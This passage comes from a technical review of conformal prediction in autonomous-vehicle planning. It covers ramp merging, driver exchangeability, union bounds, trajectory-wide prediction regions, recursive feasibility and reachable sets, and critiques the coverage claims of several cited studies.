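The extra margin makes merging much harder in dense traffic. With a threshold of 1.2 seconds and a headway of 1.5 seconds, a vehicle merging between two human drivers must keep 2.7 seconds from both forecasts, so the forecasts must be at least 5.4 seconds apart. With perfect predictions, 3.0 seconds would be enough. Vehicles in a lane that carries 1,500 an hour are 2.4 seconds apart on average, so a driver usually has to make room, and a forecast made without the merging vehicle's plan can't show which one will.

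*Safe-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Technology Using Conformal Prediction Results* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same methods in a more general planner. An LSTM predicts driver behaviour, conformal prediction measures the uncertainty, and model predictive control (MPC) chooses the path. MPC plans a short time ahead, applies the first control and then replans. The safety margin uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. If the safety condition changes by at most $L$ for each metre of error in the other car's position, a margin of $L$ times the conformal threshold covers every position in the prediction set. The same reasoning applies to the merge, with $L=1$, because an arrival one second later changes the headway by at most one second.

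### Real drivers tested the predictions, simulated drivers tested the planner

The recordings come from exiD, a German dataset of drone footage. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) describes it as 92 recordings from seven motorway interchanges, covering about 16 hours of traffic and roughly 69,000 vehicles. Bang and colleagues calibrated on 500 trajectories and tested on another 100. The target coverage was 90%, and the intervals contained the true arrival time 91.28% of the time, averaged over time steps and merge points.

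This is a good result, but its two decimal places overstate its precision. Each test driver contributes many checks, which tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the evidence amounts to 100 independent trials, which would be compatible with a true coverage of about 86% to 97%.

The published average also doesn't show how the errors were distributed among drivers. Perhaps 91 drivers stayed inside their intervals throughout and nine stayed outside. Or perhaps every driver was outside for 9% of the time steps, in which case a planner that recalculates 25 times a second would use at least one wrong interval in every encounter.

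Bang and colleagues selected their calibration trajectories at random from a large collection. If they selected the test trajectories in the same way, the random draw made the two groups close to exchangeable. In that case, the test confirms that the procedure works on real driving errors, but it can't show whether drivers at another interchange or in another season resemble those in the recordings.

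The planner never met a recorded driver. For the control tests, Bang and colleagues created simulated drivers from the intelligent driver model with an added term that makes them yield:

$$u_n = u_{\text{IDM}} - \rho_n\, e^{-\alpha\,\Delta p^2}.$$

The acceleration $u_n$ is the driver's usual acceleration minus a reduction that grows as the distance Δp to the automated vehicle shrinks. The parameter $\rho_n$ is the driver's altruism, and α sets how quickly the reduction fades with distance. For example, with $\rho_n$ at 2 m/s² and α at 0.01 per square metre, the reduction is 2 m/s² for a driver level with the vehicle, 0.7 m/s² at 10 metres and almost zero at 20 metres. A driver with zero altruism ignores the vehicle.

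For these tests, they trained the network on 3,000 trajectories and calibrated it on 3,000. They showed two runs. In one, the vehicle first tried to merge between drivers 1 and 2 but ended up behind driver 2. In the other, with different altruism levels and initial speeds, it merged ahead of driver 2. The runs show that the planner can respond to different drivers, but two examples are too few to establish how often it keeps the required headway. The simulated drivers also have the built-in collision avoidance that Zhou and colleagues warned about. Liang and colleagues likewise tested their controller on simulated cases.

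### Are the drivers exchangeable?

Bang and colleagues explicitly assume that drivers are exchangeable and prove that the pairs of hidden state and arrival time used for calibration are then exchangeable too. The proof is short because the network processes every driver's history in the same way. The validity of the calibration therefore depends mostly on whether drivers are in fact exchangeable.

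To handle trucks, Bang and colleagues suggest adding the vehicle type to the data. This makes the coverage guarantee hold on average across cars and trucks, as long as their proportions stay the same, but not for trucks alone. If 10% of vehicles are trucks, coverage of 93% for cars and 63% for trucks still averages 90%. Bang and colleagues' network doesn't take vehicle type as an input, so a truck gets the same width of interval as a car.

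Calibrating trucks separately would solve this. According to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), exiD includes vehicle types, so an engineer could do it with the existing recordings. If 10% of the trajectories come from trucks, a calibration set of 500 would contain about 50 truck trajectories, enough for a 90% coverage target but not for much stricter ones.

The assumption also means, as Bang and colleagues acknowledge, that human drivers don't distinguish automated vehicles from human-driven ones. A driver who recognises an automated vehicle might leave it extra room, or might push ahead, believing it will always give way. Even drivers who can't tell the difference may respond differently if the vehicle merges differently. *Evaluation of Connected Vehicle Identification-Aware Mixed Traffic Freeway Cooperative Merging* (2024) found three habits among exiD's ramp drivers, who merged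 near the start, middle or end of the merging lane. The calibration errors reflect responses to all three, whereas the planner always takes the earliest merge it classifies as safe. This is a case of the interaction-driven shift described earlier.

Position in the queue is a further difficulty. Predictions matter most for the two drivers on either side of the planner's intended gap, and these drivers are not chosen at random. The one behind has a vehicle merging directly in front, which many of the calibration drivers did not. These two may therefore not be exchangeable with randomly chosen drivers from old scenes, even though a randomly chosen driver from a new scene may well be.

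A direct test would be to calibrate in one place and measure coverage in another. The data for this exist. *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (2025) uses exiD and a similar drone dataset from Hong Kong with nearly 100,000 vehicle trajectories from five locations.

### Three drivers and ten merge points

Bang and colleagues claim that applying the wider headway to every driver keeps the vehicle clear of all of them at once with probability at least 1 − ε. But each interval covers only one driver. If three intervals each miss 10% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 27%. It rises to 30% if the misses never coincide and falls to 10% if they always do. A slow car delays those behind it, so some misses probably coincide, but the guarantee can't rely on that.

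The claim does hold if the merge point and the gap are fixed in advance. Suppose the vehicle will merge between driver A in front and driver B behind, and nobody overtakes. The headway can be too short only if A arrives later than A's interval or B arrives earlier than B's. Anyone ahead of A arrives before A, and anyone behind B arrives after B, so they can make the headway too short only if A or B does. If A and B are exchangeable, the chance that A is late plus the chance that B is early equals one driver's total chance of a miss, which is at most ε. The 90% figure therefore holds for the whole lane, although the paper doesn't give this argument.

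The planner, however, chooses both the gap and the merge point after it receives the forecasts. It searches for openings, and a wrong forecast can show an opening where there is none, so the choice can depend on the prediction errors. Bang and colleagues argue that separate intervals for the ten merge points are enough because the vehicle merges at only one of them. That argument would hold if the choice were independent of the errors.

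In hypothetical traffic so dense that none of ten merge points is safe, each forecast has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a gap and a 5% chance of a harmless miss, so every interval has 90% coverage. If errors at the ten points were independent, the planner would find at least one false opening in $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%, of encounters. If the errors always coincided, the figure would be 5%. A driver who is a second late at one point will probably be about a second late at the next, so the true figure may be much closer to 5%. The 91.28% figure doesn't show whether this is so, because it averages over all merge points and not just the ones the planner would select.

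One remedy is a union bound, which divides the allowed miscoverage among all the intervals. Three drivers and ten merge points give 30 intervals, so each needs an ε of 0.1/30, or 1/300. With 500 calibration trajectories, the required rank is ⌈501 × 299/300⌉ = 500, so the threshold is the largest score instead of the 451st. With six drivers, the required rank is 501, so the threshold becomes infinite and the planner can't merge.

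This still covers only one time step. The planner makes a new choice at every step, and a five-second approach has 125 steps. Covering all 3,750 intervals in this way would require at least 37,499 calibration trajectories, more than half the vehicles in exiD.

A less wasteful approach is to calculate one score per recorded scene, the largest error over all drivers and merge points. If the scenes are exchangeable, using the 451st smallest of 500 such scores as the threshold ensures that all 30 intervals hold at once with 90% probability. This requires 500 scenes instead of 500 drivers. The merge point that is hardest to predict, usually the furthest away, dominates the score unless the engineer first divides each error by a typical error for that point. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls the union bound naive for the similar problem of covering every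 step of a trajectory, and uses a joint score with optimised weights instead. Another option is to calibrate the clearance of the selected plan, as *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* does.

### Will there still be a plan at the next step?

A planner that constantly recalculates also needs a guarantee that if it has a valid plan now, it will have one at the next step. Bang and colleagues give a proof that this holds whenever the thresholds never grow, $C^{\ell}(t+1) \le C^{\ell}(t)$. In their proof, a merge time $T$ that satisfies the constraint at time $t$ also satisfies it at $t+1$, because the required margin is no larger.

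The proof wrongly keeps the old forecast at $t+1$, when the constraint uses a new one, $\mu_n^{\ell}(t+1)$. Suppose the forecast is 6.0 seconds, the threshold is 1.2 seconds and the headway is 1.5 seconds, and the vehicle plans to merge at 8.7 seconds. At the next step, the threshold falls to 1.1 seconds but the forecast moves to 6.3 seconds. The earliest merge behind this driver is now at 8.9 seconds, so the old plan is no longer valid even though the interval became narrower.

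The argument works if the forecast moves by no more than the threshold shrinks:

$$|\mu_n^{\ell}(t+1)-\mu_n^{\ell}(t)| \;\le\; C^{\ell}(t)-C^{\ell}(t+1).$$

This means each new interval must lie inside the previous one. In the example, the interval moved from [4.8, 7.2] to [5.2, 7.4], so its upper end is outside the previous interval. An engineer could enforce nesting by using only the overlap of all the intervals so far. But the overlap contains the true arrival time only if every one of those intervals did, so the calibration would have to cover all time steps jointly.

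One of the simulated runs seems to illustrate the problem. The planner merges as early as it can, so when it switched from the gap between drivers 1 and 2 to a later one, the earlier plan had presumably become invalid, because either a threshold had grown or a forecast had changed.

Bang and colleagues note that the vehicle can also slow down and let everyone pass, provided no new cars arrive. However, their model requires the vehicle to keep moving at some minimum speed. If that minimum is 10 metres per second and 150 metres of ramp remain, the vehicle reaches the end within 15 seconds, whether or not the lane is clear. Allowing it to stop would be safer, but would require changing the model, which assumes that every position corresponds to exactly one time.

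### Work since 2024

More recent predictors model vehicle motion more closely. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, forecast acceleration and turning rate, then pass random samples of these through a model of how a car moves. From three seconds of observations, they predict regions for the car's position over the next five seconds and calibrate these regions with conformal prediction. They report that both versions of their method can reach the desired average coverage after calibration. Their recordings of real German drivers come from highD, which covers straight motorway sections without ramps. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, count 5,600 complete lane changes among its 110,000 vehicles, but the data include no ramp merges.

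Other researchers predict several vehicles together, which is relevant to covering three drivers at once. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains that a joint forecast can have one driver yield while another goes ahead, whereas separate forecasts may have both yield or both go ahead. A computationally light method in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) combines separate forecasts by multiplying their confidence scores. Three vehicles with six possible futures each give 216 combinations. However, multiplying the scores treats the drivers as independent, so it adds no information about who will yield to whom. Better joint forecasts would make the scene-level scores smaller, but the forecasts would still need calibration.

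For adaptive cruise control, *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses a one-sided bound on how hard the car in front may brake. If the car brakes harder than that, the safety condition is no longer guaranteed. A merging planner could also use one-sided bounds, because the dangerous errors are the driver in front arriving later than predicted and the driver behind arriving earlier than predicted. If drivers near ramps slow down more often than they speed up, the planner could leave less room when merging ahead of someone than when merging behind.

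Some planners test whether a driver will yield. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) updates its estimate of each driver's intentions during the merge and chooses actions that help reveal them. In a simulated merge in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the vehicle accelerates briefly to provoke a response and then merges in front, whereas the other planners in the comparison fall back behind. The planner used this probing mode for only 8.6% of the manoeuvre. Probing deliberately changes what the other driver does, so intervals calibrated on recordings without probing would lose their coverage guarantee.

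In *Human-Like Decision Making for Automatic Lane Changes at Congested Highway On-Ramp*, Woo, Nishimura and Iwasa (2026) address heavy traffic, where the 5.4-second gap from the earlier example would hardly ever appear. They collected data from people in a driving simulator and built a method that imitates how those people choose a gap.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) makes the forecast depend on the automated vehicle's own plan, which the network of Bang and colleagues can't do. In 20 on-ramp merges its planner had no collisions, compared with collision rates of 10% and 25% for two alternatives. The average speed was about 2.5 metres per second, far below normal motorway speeds. With only 20 runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

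## Planning a whole trajectory around prediction regions

In the merge, a single number, the time of arrival, described each driver. A vehicle crossing a busy intersection has to stay clear of everyone else throughout the crossing, so its planner needs prediction sets for whole trajectories. Lindemann and colleagues built such a planner in 2023, and much later work builds on it. They tested it only around simulated pedestrians. The mathematics also applies to human drivers, but the tests don't show how predictable drivers are.

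### From one time step to a trajectory

The drive lasts $T$ time steps. At step $t$, an LSTM forecasts each pedestrian's position at every later step $\tau$. The nonconformity score is the largest distance between forecast and actual position among all pedestrians in the scene. One radius therefore covers all of them at once, whereas each interval in Bang and colleagues' merge planner covered a single driver.

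As in the merge, each time step needs its own calibration, so Lindemann and colleagues run the split procedure separately for each pair of $t$ and $\tau$. If $y_\tau$ is the true position and $\hat y_{\tau|t}$ the forecast made at step $t$, this gives a radius $C_{\tau|t}$ with

$$P\big(\|y_\tau-\hat y_{\tau|t}\| \le C_{\tau|t}\big) \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon',$$

where ε′ is the miscoverage rate for one step. A vehicle that plans all $T$ steps needs all $T$ regions to hold together. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

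$$P(\text{a miss at some step}) \;\le\; \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} P(\text{a miss at step }\tau) \;\le\; T\varepsilon'.$$

Setting ε′ = ε/T brings the total down to ε. This is the same union bound as in the merge, applied to time steps instead of drivers and merge points. With 2,000 calibration trajectories, 20 steps and ε at 0.05, each step's region may miss 0.25% of the time, and its radius is the 1,996th smallest error.

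The union bound holds however the errors at different steps are related, although Tonkens, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Safe Long-Horizon Planning in Dynamic Environments*, describe it as assuming independence. If the errors were independent, the bound would be nearly tight. With 20 steps that each miss 0.25% of the time, 4.9% of trajectories would contain at least one miss, close to the 5% allowed. The bound becomes conservative when misses occur together. A pedestrian who turns back at step 5 will probably be outside the regions for steps 6, 7 and 8 too. If all the misses fell on the same few trajectories, only 0.25% of trajectories would contain one, a twentieth of what the user allowed. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this conservatism grows with $T$ until the bounds are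 impractical for planning.

### From a region to a safety margin

The planner describes safety with a function $c(x,y)$ of the vehicle's position $x$ and the pedestrian's position $y$, which is zero or more when the two are far enough apart. If they must stay half a metre apart, $c$ can be the distance between them minus 0.5. Since the planner only has the forecast, it imposes a stricter condition:

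$$c(x_\tau,\hat y_{\tau|t}) \;\ge\; L\,C_{\tau|t}.$$

Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant from the merging section, the most that $c$ can change for each metre the pedestrian moves. If the pedestrian is inside the region, the forecast is wrong by at most $C_{\tau|t}$, so

$$c(x_\tau,y_\tau) \;\ge\; c(x_\tau,\hat y_{\tau|t}) - L\,\|y_\tau-\hat y_{\tau|t}\| \;\ge\; L\,C_{\tau|t}-L\,C_{\tau|t} \;=\; 0.$$

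For a plain distance, $L$ is 1. With a radius of 1.2 metres, the vehicle must plan to stay at least 1.7 metres from the forecast position.

The margin depends on how the engineer writes the function. Requiring the squared distance minus 0.25 to be at least zero enforces the same half-metre rule, but at an intersection 50 metres across, this function can change by up to 100 for each metre the pedestrian moves. The margin becomes 120, so the vehicle has to stay 11 metres from the forecast. A plan that does this is still safe, but the vehicle may no longer have any way through the intersection.

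Even with the plain distance, the optimisation is hard to solve because a vehicle may pass a pedestrian on the left or on the right but can't take the path halfway between. Lindemann and colleagues use Ipopt, a general-purpose solver that improves a plan step by step. It can get stuck on one side, so it may fail to find a plan even when one exists.

### Planning once and replanning at every step

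Lindemann and colleagues prove two theorems about plans that satisfy this constraint. Both assume that the pedestrians' movements don't depend on what the vehicle does.

The open-loop theorem applies to a vehicle that plans the entire drive at the start and then follows the plan without taking new observations. The planner uses the $T$ regions computed at step zero. If the optimisation has a solution, the whole drive is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. However, forecasts far into the future are poor, so the later regions are large. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues add that engineers usually avoid open-loop control when a system must handle uncertainty and noise.

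The closed-loop theorem applies to MPC, where the vehicle replans after every step and so commits only to its next position. That position must satisfy the constraint for the one-step-ahead region $C_{t+1|t}$. The union bound is therefore over the $T$ one-step-ahead regions, which are much smaller than the late regions in the open-loop plan. The safety proof doesn't use the regions further ahead, but they help keep the vehicle out of positions that leave it no safe next move.

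The closed-loop theorem assumes that the optimisation is solvable at every step. If it fails at some point in 3% of drives and the vehicle has no safe fallback, the guaranteed probability of a safe drive drops from 95% to 92% when ε is 0.05. Calibrating the predictor doesn't measure this failure rate, which depends on the vehicle, the road and the crowd as well as the forecasts.

### Results with simulated pedestrians

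For the first test, Lindemann and colleagues used ORCA, a simulator of people walking around one another. They generated 4,500 trajectories of a scene with three pedestrians and trained on 2,000, calibrated on 2,000 and tested on 500. Each trajectory had 20 steps of an eighth of a second. At a 95% target, the regions computed at step zero all contained the pedestrians' actual positions in 498 of the 500 test trajectories (99.6%). The target required only 475, so the regions were larger than necessary.

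They also compared the two kinds of planning on these 500 trajectories, using the sum of squared speeds. Lower values are better, which favours short, slow routes. The sum averaged 414 for the open-loop planner and 367.1 for the closed-loop one, which is 11% lower.

The second test took place in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians who had random starting points, destinations and speeds. The experiment used 1,000 trajectories for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. Each run lasted 30 seconds, and the car replanned twice a second, looking five seconds ahead. No open-loop plan existed for the full 30 seconds. The closed-loop planner broke the safety constraint in one of the 100 runs.

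Lindemann and colleagues take the one violation in 100 runs as confirmation of the theorem, which they say allows at most five. But the theorem limits only the probability of a violation, so more than five can occur in 100 runs. One violation in 100 is also compatible with a true rate between almost zero and about 5%.

The constraint also applies only at the time steps. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) states that its own joint guarantee doesn't cover the moments between the listed times. A car at 10 metres per second travels five metres in half a second, enough to cross a pedestrian's path between two checks. An engineer would need shorter steps or an extra margin for the movement in between.

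### Where the CARLA planner departs from the theorem

A 30-second drive at two steps per second has 60 steps, but Lindemann and colleagues calculated the regions with $T = 30$ because they had a limited number of calibration trajectories. With $T = 60$, the regions would still have been finite, but the required rank would have been ⌈1501 × (1 − 0.05/60)⌉ = 1,500, so the largest error would have set each radius. With $T = 30$, the rank is 1,499, one place lower. However, a miscoverage rate of 0.05/30 per step adds up to 10% over 60 steps, so the union bound supports a 90% guarantee for the full drive instead of 95%.

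The theorem needs a separate radius each time the car makes a forecast. For a given number of steps ahead, these radii were similar throughout the drive, so Lindemann and colleagues simplified by using the smallest one everywhere. That radius is too small for all the other moments. Using the largest would have preserved the guarantee and probably made the regions only slightly larger. In this test, the one-step-ahead regions still held 99.985% of the time, above the required 99.83%.

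The slack variables are a more serious departure. They change the constraint to

$$c(x_\tau,\hat y_{\tau|t}) \;\ge\; L\,C_{\tau|t}-s_\tau,\qquad s_\tau\ge 0,$$

with a penalty on $s_\tau$ in the cost, so the car can violate the margin whenever no other plan exists. If the margin is 1.2 metres and the slack is 0.5, the car may plan to pass 1.2 metres from the forecast position instead of 1.7. A pedestrian could then be inside the prediction region and still come within half a metre of the car. The theorem therefore covers only drives in which the slack for the next step stays at zero.

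Lindemann and colleagues added the slack because their planner used a simple bicycle model of the car's motion, and the car in CARLA moved differently. This mismatch is itself a problem because the proof assumes that the car arrives exactly where the model predicts. The one violation could have come from a wrong forecast, the slack, or the car's deviation from the model.

Conformal prediction can also account for such a mismatch. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) calibrates the difference between a simple motion model and the real system, then tightens the planner's constraints by the resulting threshold. A plan that satisfies the tightened constraints in the model is safe for the real system at the chosen rate. To cover errors in both the car's and the pedestrians' motion, an engineer could divide ε between the two.

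### One score for the whole trajectory

The single score per scene suggested for the merge also works over time. Each calibration trajectory's score is its largest error over all time steps, so no union bound is needed. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) gives short proofs of both methods, and the proof for the maximum score uses only the ordinary rank argument.

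With 1,500 calibration trajectories and ε at 0.05, the union bound over 30 steps uses the 1,499th smallest error at each step. The maximum score method uses the score of rank ⌈1501 × 0.95⌉ = 1,426, however many steps there are. It also lowers the minimum number of calibration trajectories from 599 to 19.

The lower rank doesn't necessarily mean smaller regions, because the two ranks refer to different lists. The union bound ranks the errors at one step, while the other method ranks the largest error of each trajectory, which usually comes late in the forecast. Suppose errors are mostly below 0.3 metres at the first step but reach 3 metres at the last. The other method's threshold might then be 2.5 metres, which would be the radius at every step. The last region might be smaller than with the union bound, but the first would be several times larger. This is worse for a planner that constantly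 replans, because the closed-loop proof relies only on the first region.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, solve this by weighting the steps. Their score is

$$R=\max(\alpha_1 R_1,\dots,\alpha_T R_T),$$

where $R_t$ is the error at step $t$ and the weights add up to 1. If the threshold is $C$, the radius at step $t$ is $C/\alpha_t$. Late steps generally get small weights and therefore large radii. An optimisation chooses the weights that make the threshold as small as possible, using a separate part of the calibration data so that the remaining trajectories stay exchangeable with the new one.

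Good weights should make the regions smaller than the union bound does. In the example with 1,500 trajectories, the union bound leaves one error above the radius at each of the 30 steps, so at most 30 trajectories leave their regions at some point. The maximum score allows 74 to do so. An engineer could therefore shrink all the union-bound radii by the same factor, or at worst leave them unchanged, and still satisfy the rank rule. But this takes the weights from the same trajectories that set the threshold, which the guarantee doesn't allow. Weights from separate data will fit less well, so only a comparison on real errors can show how much smaller the regions become.

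Cleaveland and colleagues made that comparison on 1,291 simulated pedestrian trajectories from ORCA, using 50 to choose the weights and 596 to calibrate. Over 100 random splits, their regions were much smaller than the union bound's and covered 95.6% of whole trajectories at a 95% target, compared with 99.5% for the union bound. On simulated altitude forecasts for a fighter jet, coverage was 95.3% against 99.3%, but the reduction in size was smaller. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute the greater reduction in the pedestrian test to a longer tail in the pedestrian errors, which makes the radius grow more between the 95% and 99.75% quantiles. The pedestrian test also had so few calibration trajectories that the union bound had to use the largest error at every step, which probably made it look worse than it would with more data.

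Tonkens and colleagues tested a related method on recordings of real pedestrians. They used a copula, a function that describes how errors at different steps occur together, to choose a radius for each step so that the pedestrian would stay inside all 12 regions with the target probability. At a 90% target, the union bound covered 98.4% of trajectories and the copula method covered 92.6%. The copula method reduced the total area of the regions along a trajectory from 403.8 to 204.2 square metres. The predictor's own Gaussian regions covered only 2.86% of trajectories.

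The maximum score is still in use. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) applies it to a vehicle with a trailer, taking the largest normalised error over all pose coordinates and time steps. Uncertainty about orientation matters more with a trailer, because a small error in angle can move the trailer a long way sideways.

### When the regions leave no way through

Tonkens and colleagues also measured how much large regions restrict a planner. In 1,000 test scenes, a robot planned an open-loop route past five recorded pedestrians.

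| Planner | Collision rate | Average distance left to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts without regions | 37.7% | 0.6 m |
| Union bound | 0.8% | 9.5 m |
| Copula | 1.1% | 5.8 m |

Both conformal planners collided far less often than the 10% their target allowed, because a pedestrian outside the predicted region is usually not in the robot's way. But they often stopped well short of the goal. In one scene, the union-bound planner couldn't reach the goal, while the copula planner did.

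Chen and colleagues encountered this problem in 2020 with simulated cars. Their planner was also an MPC with slack variables, and it avoided an ellipse around every manoeuvre that their network predicted as possible for a neighbouring car. In 1,000 motorway simulations of 20 seconds each, it had seven frontal or side collisions and 20 rear-end collisions. Almost all of them happened when the surrounding cars had left no safe plan. Those cars picked their manoeuvres at random from the ones the network allowed, so they trapped the vehicle in ways that Chen and colleagues consider unrealistic. When the planner ignored the car directly behind, it had no frontal or side collisions. In the 2023 paper, Lindemann and colleagues object that this predictor represents every possible future by a fixed collection of recorded trajectories and therefore can't support a safety guarantee for trajectories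 unlike those in the collection.

One response is to lower the confidence level until a path appears. In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) let a robot use a different level at each step, and use the union bound to limit the overall miss rate to the sum of the miss rates at each step. For example, with 19 steps at 99.9% and one narrow passage at 97%, the overall miss rate is at most 4.9%. With all 20 steps at 95%, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The calculation also assumes that each level holds for the path the robot takes, but standard conformal prediction ensures this only for levels chosen before the forecasts are known.

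Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, keep the confidence level fixed and change which regions the planner has to avoid. Their starting point is the fault that appeared in the merge, where a new forecast could invalidate a plan that had been safe a moment earlier. In their planner, a future position is acceptable if it is safe according to at least one of the forecasts made so far:

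$$\max_{0\le s\le t}\big\{c(x_\tau,\hat y_{\tau|s})-L\,C_{\tau|s}\big\}\;\ge\;0.$$

Suppose the first forecast puts a pedestrian's final region one metre short of the robot's goal, and a later forecast moves the region onto the goal. If both regions contain the pedestrian's true position, the pedestrian must be where they overlap, so the goal is still safe. New forecasts can only add acceptable positions, so the rest of the old plan remains available. If the optimisation has a solution at the start, it therefore has one at every later step.

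Planning a whole trajectory around prediction regions requires every region from every forecast to hold jointly. A drive of 20 steps has 210 pairs of forecast time and target time. A union bound over these pairs at ε = 0.1 would need at least 2,099 calibration trajectories, and Stamouli and colleagues had 610. They instead divide each error by the largest error for the same pair in the training data, and use the maximum of these normalized errors as the trajectory's score.

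In the ORCA simulation, the 2023 planner classified the robot's goal as safe at step 0 but unsafe at step 2, which left it without a plan, while the new planner still had one. This comparison used a single trajectory, so it is unclear how often this happens. In a separate test on 1,000 trajectories with a 90% coverage target, the new regions contained 973 trajectories and the 2023 regions contained 984. The paper concludes from these counts that the new regions are tighter. But regions based on the maximum score should have contained about 900. With 610 calibration trajectories, chance could plausibly raise that count to 930, but hardly to 973. The test trajectories were probably easier to predict than the calibration ones, so these counts are a poor measure of how much tighter the new regions are.

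A larger limitation is that a plan for the whole drive must exist at the start, a condition the open-loop planner could not meet in the 30-second CARLA test. Tighter regions would help, but forecasts for half a minute ahead will remain poor.

A planner that looks only five seconds ahead avoids this condition, but each time it replans, it has to add a final step that the old plan didn't contain. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) handles this by making every plan end in a set of safe states, where a backup control rule can keep the system. The old plan plus one step of the backup rule is then always a valid new plan. The proof applies to linear dynamics. For a car, the safe ending might be a standstill, which is reasonable before a pedestrian crossing but dangerous in a motorway lane with traffic approaching from behind.

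## Prediction sets that follow how vehicles move

The planners in the previous section put a circle around each forecast, because their nonconformity score is the distance between the forecast and the actual position. This works for pedestrians, who can step in any direction. A car mostly moves forwards, so a forecast is usually much less accurate along the road than across it.

### Why a circle covers too much road

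Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road and 0.3 metres across it. A circle that contains 90% of the true positions has a radius of 3.3 metres and an area of 34 square metres. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, it extends about 1.5 metres into each neighbouring lane, where the car hardly ever goes. An ellipse with the same coverage extends 4.3 metres forwards and backwards but only 0.6 metres to each side, and has an area of 8.7 square metres.

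To get the ellipse, the engineer divides each error by its typical size in that direction:

$$S=\sqrt{\left(\frac{e_{\text{along}}}{2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{e_{\text{across}}}{0.3}\right)^2}.$$

Calibration then works as before. The rank argument holds for any score function chosen before calibration, so the circle and the ellipse have the same guarantee. A better score makes the sets smaller, but even a very bad one keeps the guarantee. If the engineer swapped the 2 and the 0.3, the ellipse would lie across the road and calibration would enlarge it to 227 square metres, but it would still contain 90% of the positions.

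The set with the smallest area isn't always best for the planner, though. A vehicle following in the same lane would have more room with the circle, because it extends only 3.3 metres back.

Circular prediction sets work less well at junctions. After three seconds, a car approaching at 10 metres per second could be 30 metres further on, or 15 metres further on and 15 metres to the left. These positions are 21 metres apart. If the predictor always forecasts "straight on" and one driver in five turns left, a circle with 90% coverage must include half of the turning drivers, so its radius is about 21 metres and its area about 1,400 square metres. Two circles with a 3-metre radius, one around each position, would cover 57 square metres and leave a gap that the automated vehicle might use.

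### From control bounds to reachable sets

Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, calibrate errors in a driver's acceleration and turning rate instead of errors in position. They then calculate where the car could go, using a simple model of its motion:

$$\dot x=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y=v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot v=u_1,\qquad \dot\theta=u_2.$$

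The car has position $(x,y)$, speed $v$ and heading $\theta$, and the driver controls the acceleration $u_1$ and the turning rate $u_2$. A neural network called Trajectron++ forecasts both controls for each half-second of the next three seconds, along with measures of its uncertainty.

Quantile regression uses these measures to make a first estimate of the error range. It fits a line that a chosen share of errors should fall below. For the 97.5% line, the fit penalizes an error above the line 39 times as much as an equally distant error below it, so the line moves up until only about 2.5% of errors exceed it. A second line marks the lower end of the range. Muthali and colleagues update both lines after every new observation.

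Conformal calibration then adjusts the range with an online method, Rolling Risk Control, which widens the bounds after a miss and narrows them slightly after a success. Unlike the split procedure, this method doesn't require exchangeable cases. However, it controls only the long-run share of misses, so it provides little assurance about any particular moment.

The last step, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, solves a partial differential equation to find every state the car can reach with controls inside the bounds. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, with bounds of ±1 m/s² on acceleration and ±0.05 radians per second on turning. After one second, it can be up to 0.5 metres ahead of or behind its constant-speed position, or up to 0.25 metres to either side. After three seconds, these distances grow to 4.5 and about 2.2 metres. The set is longer than it is wide and contains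 only positions the motion model allows. Muthali and colleagues also include the positions the car could have passed through on the way, to cover the time between steps.

### What the calibration of controls guarantees

To cover the three nearest vehicles together at a miscoverage rate of ε, Muthali and colleagues calibrate each vehicle's prediction set at a rate of $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{1/3}$, which is 1.70% when ε is 0.05. This formula assumes that the vehicles act independently given the past, which may fail if the predictor is wrong about a whole queue of vehicles at once. A union bound gives 1.67% without this assumption, so assuming independence gains almost nothing.

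A larger problem is that Muthali and colleagues calibrate each time step separately and then claim the same coverage for the position. The reachable set is certain to contain the car after three seconds only if the controls stay inside their bounds at all six steps. If the controls leave their bounds 1.7% of the time at each step, the chance of this happening at least once could be as high as 10% for one vehicle and 31% for three. The theory therefore doesn't support the 95% coverage they claim for later positions. In practice, a car whose controls briefly leave the bounds will often still be inside the set, because the set also allows for drivers who keep their controls at the limit throughout.

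### Results on recorded traffic and a runway

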